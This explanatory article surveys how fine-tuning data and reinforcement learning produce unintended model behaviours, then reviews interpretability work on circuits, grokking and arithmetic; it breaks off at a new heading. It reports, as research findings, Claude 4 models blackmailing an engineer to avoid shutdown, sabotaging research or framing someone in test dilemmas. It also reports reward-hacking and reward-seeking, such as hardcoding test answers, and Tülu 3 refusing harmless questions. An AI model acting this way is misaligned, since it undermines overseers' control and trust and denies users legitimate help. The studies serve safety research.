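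Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failure rates but did not eliminate them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and these describe the intended behaviour in detail. In Tülu 3, almost any added context helped. The model was less likely to reject a true fact after examples of an assistant accepting true facts, after unrelated exchanges and even after examples of the assistant rejecting claims. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to short, isolated questions in a certain format, and that any preceding text made the prompt less like those questions.

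### From a failure to its source

Researchers can check such explanations for Tülu 3, because the nonprofit Ai2 released all of the model's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Murray and colleagues searched the examples with a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features).

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies at length with code. One language model lists ten attributes of the reply without seeing the rubric, so that it describes what the reply does, not just that it broke the instructions. A second model picks the attributes most responsible for the violation, such as "provides extensive code examples". TURF finds the 1,000 closest matches among attributes of the training replies, then counts which features occur in the corresponding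 training prompts. In this example, 847 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mentioned Python and three from prompts in Korean. TURF identifies the trigger as the feature of the failing prompt that occurs most often in these training prompts.

The count does not adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature found in nearly every prompt would get a high count for any behaviour. The attributions are therefore hypotheses that need support from other evidence.

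Good evidence supports some of these attributions. Tülu 3 tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary, and TURF traced this to formal coding prompts, with a count of 831. A single coding dataset contains 85% of the roughly 2,000 occurrences of "elucidate" in the training data. The model also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 prompts taught the model who had created it, but they accounted for 212 of the 1,000 matches. The model had apparently learned to answer "Ai2" to any question about who created an AI system.

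### Effects on test scores

Two experiments changed the format of test questions but not their content. The first added LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical notation, to maths questions. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets, and 65% of the replies use sympy, a Python library for algebra. The added markup raised Tülu 3's use of sympy by 50%. It also lowered accuracy, because Tülu 3 cannot run Python and sometimes invents the library's output, which was often wrong. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

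The second used the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which have headings such as "Context:" and call for short answers. When 1,500 logic questions appeared in this format, without any request for a short answer, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, barely changed. This suggests that Tülu 3's post-training data caused the change, since a format that made the questions harder would probably have affected Qwen2-7B too.

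### Removing the data

The most direct evidence comes from changing the training data and retraining. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training prompts have that structure, and 93% of the replies to them contain the phrase. When Murray and colleagues removed it from the training replies, the retrained model never used it, so pretraining was not the source. When only some of the replies contained the phrase, how often the model used it depended on how many did.

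One dataset used to train Tülu 3 contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true attributions in questions phrased the same way, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

The researchers trained models with different numbers of these false questions and of similar questions about real inventions. Removing false questions and adding true ones each reduced wrongful denials. All the models still rejected over 90% of false attributions, so both remedies largely preserved the intended behaviour. Removing the rest of the false-assumption dataset also reduced wrongful denials, so examples in other formats had contributed to the failure. A developer who checked only the 250 invention questions would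 have missed this part of the cause.

In the controlled experiments with pairs of text features, counterexamples also helped a classifier separate two cues that had always agreed. The same remedy worked on the invention questions, where developers had trained the behaviour by accident. Just 250 examples, less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, were enough to create the problem.

These retraining experiments did not include the later stages of post-training. Murray and colleagues compared Ai2's published versions of Tülu 3 from before and after those stages and found that some of the unintended behaviours grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The behaviours were most consistent in the 8-billion-weight model, but the larger 70-billion and 405-billion versions had also learned them.

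### Is alignment training superficial?

Most of these failures involve behaviour that is useful elsewhere, such as writing code, correcting errors or refusing, but the model learned to use it in the wrong situations. This bears on an older debate about how much post-training teaches. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and others proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged its replies to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

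The result shows that a little data can turn a pretrained model into a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence that the data taught only format, because people who compare chat replies may judge them largely by style. A small dataset can also have a nontrivial effect, as when 250 invention questions changed whether Tülu 3 affirmed or denied true facts.

Runjin Chen and others measured the superficial part directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a paper at the 2025 NAACL conference on computational linguistics. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it works out the relationships between them. A language model turns a text $x$ into a list of internal values, $h(x)$, and a final matrix, $W$, converts these into a score for each possible next token:

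$$\text{scores} = W\,h(x).$$

The researchers used $h$ from the model before alignment, unchanged, and trained only a new final matrix, $W'$, to imitate the aligned model's output. They counted whatever $W'$ reproduced as superficial, and the rest had to come from changes deeper in the network. The superficial part accounted for much of alignment's effect on safety and on avoiding toxic language. Tasks that required reasoning or an understanding of context depended more on deeper changes. The hypothesis is therefore partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

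"Superficial" here describes how little of the network has to change, not whether the behaviour depends on a surface feature of the prompt. If $h(x)$ already represents well whether a request is harmful, a new final matrix can connect that representation to refusals that work on unfamiliar requests. Changing more of the network could still produce refusals triggered by a product name. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13 because its training data contained several refusals to give technical details of that phone.

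Reinforcement learning for reasoning also seems to depend heavily on abilities the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that this training can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that improving those strategies is sometimes a secondary source of gains. If so, a model can become much better at reasoning by choosing more suitable methods. But a higher average score does not show whether the model chooses based on the structure of a problem or on a cue such as LaTeX.

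### Training on the test, and training on reasons

If post-training examples rarely show where a behaviour should stop, adding more examples of the same kind may not help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests based on fictional dilemmas. Most of Anthropic's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools.

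Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated replies to such dilemmas with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, openness and human authority, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of replies, but explained its ethical reasons more often in the second.

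They also tried "difficult advice" conversations, a much less similar kind of data in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice without acting or using tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, correct actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, correct actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
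| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude had rewritten the advice in each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The tests could not distinguish a model that had learned general principles from one that had learned to recognise this kind of dilemma, so Kutasov and colleagues also used a separate automated audit covering a broader range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, and the model trained on difficult advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the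 newer training.

Stating reasons evidently improved scores on the original tests, but it is less certain that reasons alone explain the better audit results. The larger set of test-like dilemmas in the audit comparison appears to have included reasons too, yet training on the advice data gave better results with far fewer tokens. The difference in situation may also have mattered, because a model cannot learn to give good advice to a variety of users just by recognising the layout of one test.

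### Tools, names and stories

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, leaving the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these versions improved behaviour on the dilemma tests faster than the original exercises did, by a small but significant margin. This suggests that the model's good behaviour had partly depended on the format of an ordinary chat, and that irrelevant variation reduced that dependence.

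The AI's name was another cue. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then continued the text as a dramatic story, drawing on what it had learned in pretraining about how fictional AIs behave. To change those expectations, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

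Kutasov and colleagues argue that models learn to act on the constitution and not just recite it, because models that recalled its contents better also answered open-ended questions better and resorted to blackmail less. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. So they had not fully connected what they had learned about Claude with their own replies.

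### How far alignment training carries over

Despite these successes, alignment training may not usually generalise. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from the company that developed the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*.

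In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, so an agent could try a method, score it and improve it. Developers cannot select methods this way for failures that nobody has thought to measure.

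### Why varied training can favour the wrong general strategy

More varied training makes it harder for a model to succeed with a rule tied to one format. But several general strategies may work in training, and the developer may want only one of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and others, 2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks and settings, such as seeking reward.

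A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts, and each one strengthens the strategy behind it by one unit. At the start, 1% of the attempts use a general strategy that works everywhere, and the rest use habits that each work in only one environment. The general strategy gains 10 units. With 10 environments, the other 990 units are split evenly among ten habits, so each habit gains 99 units, more than the general strategy. With 990 environments, each habit gains only one unit, less than the general strategy.

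The two break even at 99 environments. If the general strategy starts out ten times rarer, in 0.1% of attempts, the break-even point rises about tenfold, to 999. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with its own toy model, similarly found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. My calculation simplifies by keeping the shares fixed, whereas a strategy that gains strength would also appear in more of the later attempts.

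How general a strategy is doesn't show whether it is the intended one. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

A coding assistant could learn either of two general strategies, working out what the user wants or working out what the grader will reward. Both lead to the same program when the grader rewards what the user wants, so training on those cases doesn't favour either strategy. When the grader makes a mistake, the second strategy earns more reward. Varied training can therefore remove narrow cues and still strengthen the unintended strategy, unless the rewards are accurate.

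*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. Reward-seeking may not be visible in a model's behaviour. For example, a model might notice that it could pass a set of software tests by writing the expected answers into its program, then decide against it because a grader would probably catch the trick. This model behaves as intended, but it might use the trick if it expected the grader to miss it.

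The evidence that reinforcement learning produces such models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and others at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions favoured the rewarded behaviour more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This would fit the framework if Olmo 3 had less varied training or rarely reasoned about reward to begin with. But the two models differ in many other ways, so testing the framework's prediction would require training copies of one model on more and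 less varied environments with the same amount of computation.

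## Studies of neurons and circuits

A model that works out what its user wants can behave exactly like one that works out what its grader will reward, and a few heuristics can give the same answers as a general procedure. Researchers look inside the network to tell such cases apart. Some methods only show which parts of an input affected the answer, while others explain how particular neurons produce it.

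### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or word of an input by how much it contributed to the output. These maps became popular partly because they seemed to expose shortcuts. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others made one for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps show what a network has learned by deliberately adding a watermark to photographs. The researchers made three versions of a collection of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark; in the second, half of each had it; and in the third, none did. Only the first version gives a network a reason to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and networks trained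 on it did so. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 92 on similar photographs but 79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The maps hardly reflected this. Each of five popular methods gave the watermark's location about twice the average importance if the test photograph had a watermark and about average importance if it did not, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had appeared mainly with dogs or equally with both animals in training explained only 2% or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, two of the methods gave the bright watermark unusually low importance.

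A map can be right to give the watermark high importance even if the network learned no shortcut. Networks trained without watermarks scored 90 on clean photographs but 85 when most of the dog photographs had one, so the watermark affected their output. A network trained on balanced watermarks may have to detect them to discount them. The maps therefore show at most that a network responds to the watermark, but a developer needs to know whether the network treats it as evidence for "dog". The researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against an answer, and that information might have helped to distinguish a network that treats the watermark as evidence from one that only responds to it.

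### Scoring neurons for a cue

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for individual neurons that respond to a cue. For each neuron $i$ and image $j$, they made a heat map of the areas that drive the neuron and kept only the hottest region, $b_{ij}$. If $m_j$ is the area that the cue covers, the neuron's spurious score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|},$$

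the average share of the hot region that lies on the cue. A neuron with 100 hot pixels, 75 of them on the cue, scores 0.75 for that image.

They applied this to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 47% of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. A ResNet18 image classifier recognised 57% of malignant lesions in new photographs, but only 37% after the researchers inserted a patch. Its neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8, and switching off those above 0.7 raised the recognition rate with the patch only from 37% to 40%.

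Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, raised it to 71%. The average spurious score of the neurons still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, so the improvement came from combining the neurons differently rather than discarding those that detect patches. Pruning connections throughout the network worked about as well (73%) but lowered the average score to 0.18.

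Le and colleagues also tried to remove every connection that processed patches. The patch then had little effect on the network's answers, but recognition of malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, evidently because some of those connections had also helped to detect cancer. In vision transformers, the researchers found no clear set of patch neurons.

The score depends on Grad-CAM, an attribution method that the watermark study did not test but that could have similar faults. The pruning results are more reliable, because they measure how the network's answers change when part of it is removed.

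### Causal tests inside a network

The simplest causal test is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to its average and measures the effect on the answer. Activation patching is more specific. It gives the component the output it would have had for a different input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to find the parts of a language model that do arithmetic:

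1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on "226 - 68 =", but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.
4. Repeat this for every component and many pairs of sums.

The components with large effects are candidates for the circuit. To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values. If $S$ is the score of the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

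$$F = \frac{S(\text{circuit only}) - S(\text{everything replaced})}{S(\text{full model}) - S(\text{everything replaced})}.$$

With scores of 0.92 for the circuit, 1 for the full model and 0.2 with everything replaced, faithfulness is 0.9.

Both kinds of test can mislead. Removing a component may have no effect because another component compensates for the loss. Removal may also exaggerate the component's importance, because later layers receive values that never occur in normal use.

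### Grokking

The most complete accounts of a circuit concern modular addition. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks of this kind and found that some rose from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after fitting the training data.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800, although an ideal learner might need only about 30. The network soon got every training sum right, but it did not solve new ones reliably until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* analyses the network's internal workings to explain this delay.

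The finished network treats addition as rotation. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, the network combines their positions with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

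$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 113. This network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113. With $k = 14$, the number 60 is at 156.1°, and doubling that angle gives 312.2°, the angle for 7. But 15 is at 309.0°, so it scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could reverse their order. The other four circles put 7 and 15 further apart. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only 1.4.

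Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The parts of the output that the researchers' explanation left out were therefore mostly harmful noise.

Knowing the final circuit allowed Nanda and colleagues to trace its growth. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on training sums without them. They found three phases:

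| Epochs | Inside the network | New sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and does not use the five frequencies | mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation circuit forms and gradually takes over from the memories | mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memories fade | accuracy rises suddenly to nearly 100% |

In a behavioural test at epoch 9,000, the network would have seemed only to memorise, although its general mechanism was nearly complete. The associations it had memorised were still interfering with its answers to new sums.

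The change seems to depend on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The rotation circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the network, grokking did not occur. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on training sums and new sums at the same time. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a competition between a family of memorising circuits and a family of generalising circuits, and hypothesises that only these two families matter to the loss in this task.

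Other networks have shown the same result. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which the network arranged the numbers on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Clock and pizza

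A network can also add on a circle without multiplying sines and cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method with the identities the "clock" and describes an alternative, the "pizza". The pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding the slice that contains the midpoint. Its score for an answer is

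$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor weakens the score as the two numbers move apart. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several circles compensates for this, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

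Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer with fixed attention. Its formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They found the clock algorithm in a transformer with ordinary attention, which can multiply. These results suggested that one task can have several general mechanisms and that small changes in design determine which one a network learns.

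Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks and downloaded the original clock and pizza models. In both designs, neurons in the first hidden layer add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, and their joint activity forms a filled disc, as expected for the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Only networks that initially kept the two inputs separate formed a different shape, a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus.

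The evidence from the first layer is strong, but the original clock network's outputs depended much less on the distance between the two numbers than the pizza network's did. The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Either way, the networks solve new sums with a general mechanism rather than stored answers.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, whereas a network trained only to add modulo 113 can be expected to specialise in that rule. Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The problems used whole numbers up to 300 and had answers the model could give as a single token.

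Patching in Llama3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. In the answer-producing layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for almost all of the computation.

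Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active across all pairs of numbers and sorted them into types:

| Type of neuron | Active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result falls in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units |
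| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same | favours 0 in subtraction |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated values | 4, 5 or 7 |

For the prompt "226 - 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another responds because 226 is even. Neurons of this second kind often pass information to later layers and do not raise the scores of particular answers themselves. No single neuron identifies 158, but several imprecise neurons can together produce the exact answer. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet the first two conditions, and of these only 158 meets the third.

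The classification covered 91% of the important neurons. It was fairly lenient, because a neuron qualified if a pattern fitted 60% of the problems to which it contributed most, and the researchers tried many patterns on each neuron. Ablation is a better test. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the type, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of heuristic neurons that did not apply to it.

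The faithfulness figure of 0.96 measures how well the circuit preserves the right answer's score on problems the model answered correctly, not the share of the model's arithmetic that the circuit explains. The figure is therefore little help in understanding errors, which for Llama3-8B ranged from 3% of additions to 16% of multiplications. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

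To trace how the mechanism developed, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of training. The final heuristics appeared gradually. In earlier versions, the neurons that would still be part of the mechanism at the end already supplied 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism.

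This looks unlike grokking, in which a rule replaces memorised answers. But even when fully trained, Pythia-6.9B had only 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so its training history is weak evidence about how a model learns to add reliably. The analysis also begins at the first checkpoint that did arithmetic well by Pythia's standards, so it would miss anything that appeared and disappeared before then.

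*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. There, a feature (here an internal signal) that was active for numbers ending in 6 and 9 made answers ending in 5 more likely. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do, which did not match the mechanism it had used.

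The two paths resemble the range and digit heuristics in Llama 3. However, the features for last digits were also active in text that contained no written sum, for example when the model had to predict the year of a numbered journal volume. Such reuse is a sign of a general-purpose mechanism, although Anthropic acknowledges that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

### Memories built on a rule

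In the grokking experiments, memorisation came first and then faded. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order in *Reason to Rote*. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them random wrong answers. For instance, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The model can fit such an example only by memorising it.

By step 4,000, the network gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers it had been given. By the end, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still solved new sums. The network may have learned the rule first because it had so many correct examples, since Nanda and colleagues also found no delay in learning the rule when they supplied more data.

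The trained network still computed the true answer to the mislabelled sums before replacing it with the memorised one. When the researchers converted the activity after an intermediate layer directly into an answer, they got the true first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. One layer later, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

They then compared the circuit for memorised errors with the circuit for correct reasoning, using a second task with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The reasoning circuit appeared to be contained in the memorisation circuit. A network must identify Adam's mentor to answer correctly. Erasing the mentor's identity from its activations also made it worse at recalling memorised false answers, even though recalling them does not in principle require this step.

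The addition network stored its errors by making small exceptions in neurons that already worked as heuristics. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564, the neuron's activity on that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but its broad pattern stayed the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, most of the memorised errors disappeared, and accuracy on new sums was 100%.

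An ideal learner would also keep the rule and store each exception alongside it. The overlap makes memories hard to remove cleanly, which may be partly why some attempts to delete them by editing weights also harm arithmetic. However, Du and colleagues studied only small networks with few wrong labels, and they expect generalisation to collapse if enough labels are wrong.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, describe a different form of storage. They trained a very small network whose inputs had more features than it had neurons. Such a network can represent most of the features by giving them overlapping patterns of activity, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when the features rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

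The network represented features of the data in superposition when the training set was large, but represented whole training examples instead when it was small. Features that each correspond to a single example are ideal for superposition, because the network processes one example at a time and so no two of them need to be active together. As the training set grew, the network moved from storing examples to storing features, and its error on new data rose before falling again.

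The two studies probably differ because the addition network already had a rule to build on when it began to memorise. The toy network had too few examples to learn the general features, so it could not use them to store memories.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the language models they studied use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Alternatively, the heuristics may be parts of an algorithm, and a list of single neurons may not show how they fit together.

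This alternative is mathematically plausible because remainders alone can identify a number exactly. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that every whole number from 0 to 1,000 leaves a different combination of remainders when divided by 7, 11 and 13. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets networks that add on circles as using an approximate version of this theorem. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency, so each of them gave only rough information about the sum. A researcher who only listed the sums that activated each neuron could have called that network a bag of heuristics too.

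The addition network that memorised errors provides similar evidence. Before it memorised anything, it solved nearly all new sums and had neurons that looked like ordinary range heuristics. Such neurons are therefore compatible with almost perfect generalisation, at least for numbers in the training range.

The labels also leave part of the calculation unexplained. Saying that a neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 describes what it detects, but leaves out the comparison of 226 with 68 that must come first. A weighted sum of the two numbers is enough to identify a range, whereas finding the last digit of the result takes a more complicated calculation.

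An error rate of 16% on multiplication is too high for an exact algorithm but possible for a noisy version of one, so it does not settle the question by itself. On average, 54% of the neurons that were important for at least one of two operators were important for both. Because each operator's set of important neurons is the same size, two operators shared about 70% of their important neurons on average. This overlap could come from shared steps of a procedure or from neurons that only respond to the size of the first number.

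A better test would be to change a proposed intermediate result inside the model. If a model represents the carry from the units column as one signal, switching that signal on should raise the answer by ten in every sum that has no carry, including sums with unfamiliar numbers. For 32 + 45, the answer should change from 77 to 87. If the model uses a loose collection of heuristics, the same change would work for some pairs of numbers and produce nonsense for others. To test unfamiliar numbers, researchers would have to train new models with whole ranges of numbers held out, because the training text of ordinary language models contains so many short sums.

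Another sign of an algorithm would be that a short description can replace the neurons without loss, as the five frequencies did for modular addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) meets a similar standard for ordinary addition. It fully verified a small transformer that adds numbers with many digits, placed it inside a larger untrained network, and found that the combined model reused much of the addition circuit for subtraction. But the verified network was specialised, so nobody had to find its circuit among billions of weights that serve other purposes.

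The design of the language models also limits the comparison. Llama 3 reads a number such as 226 as one token, so it cannot treat the digits as separate inputs the way written addition does. It also had to answer without writing out its working. A model that can do this can add long numbers column by column, and a small table of stored sums is enough to add two digits and any carry. The written procedure can therefore be completely general even if every step inside the network is a lookup.

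## Studies of whole weight matrices and representations

Circuit studies give little idea of how much of a network works the same way. Researchers can separate the weights that are used for many inputs from those used for only a few by measuring how the loss responds when the weights change.

### Loss curvature

Training leaves a network near a low point of its loss, so moving the weights a short distance in almost any direction makes the loss rise. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $u$ for a direction of unit length. After a move of distance $t$, the rise is about

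$$L(\theta + tu) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^2\, u^{\top} H u,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss. The quantity $u^{\top} H u$ is the curvature in direction $u$. The same small move costs ten times as much in a direction with curvature 10 as in one with curvature 1.

Earlier studies measured the curvature of the loss for one training example at a time and linked high curvature to memorisation, because stored answers can depend on precise weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged the curvature over many examples and linked memorisation to low curvature instead.

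High average curvature points to weights that many inputs use, because averaging lowers the curvature of directions that matter to only one item. Suppose that a network has memorised 100 items, and that each has curvature 10 in a direction of its own and none in the other items' directions. Averaged over the items, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that every item relies on, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average curvature of 1. This is ten times the average for a memorised direction, although for any one item the shared direction is only a tenth as sharp as that item's own.

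A related method measures curvature with respect to the input image instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this curvature shows when during training an image generator begins to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image the training set contained.

### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

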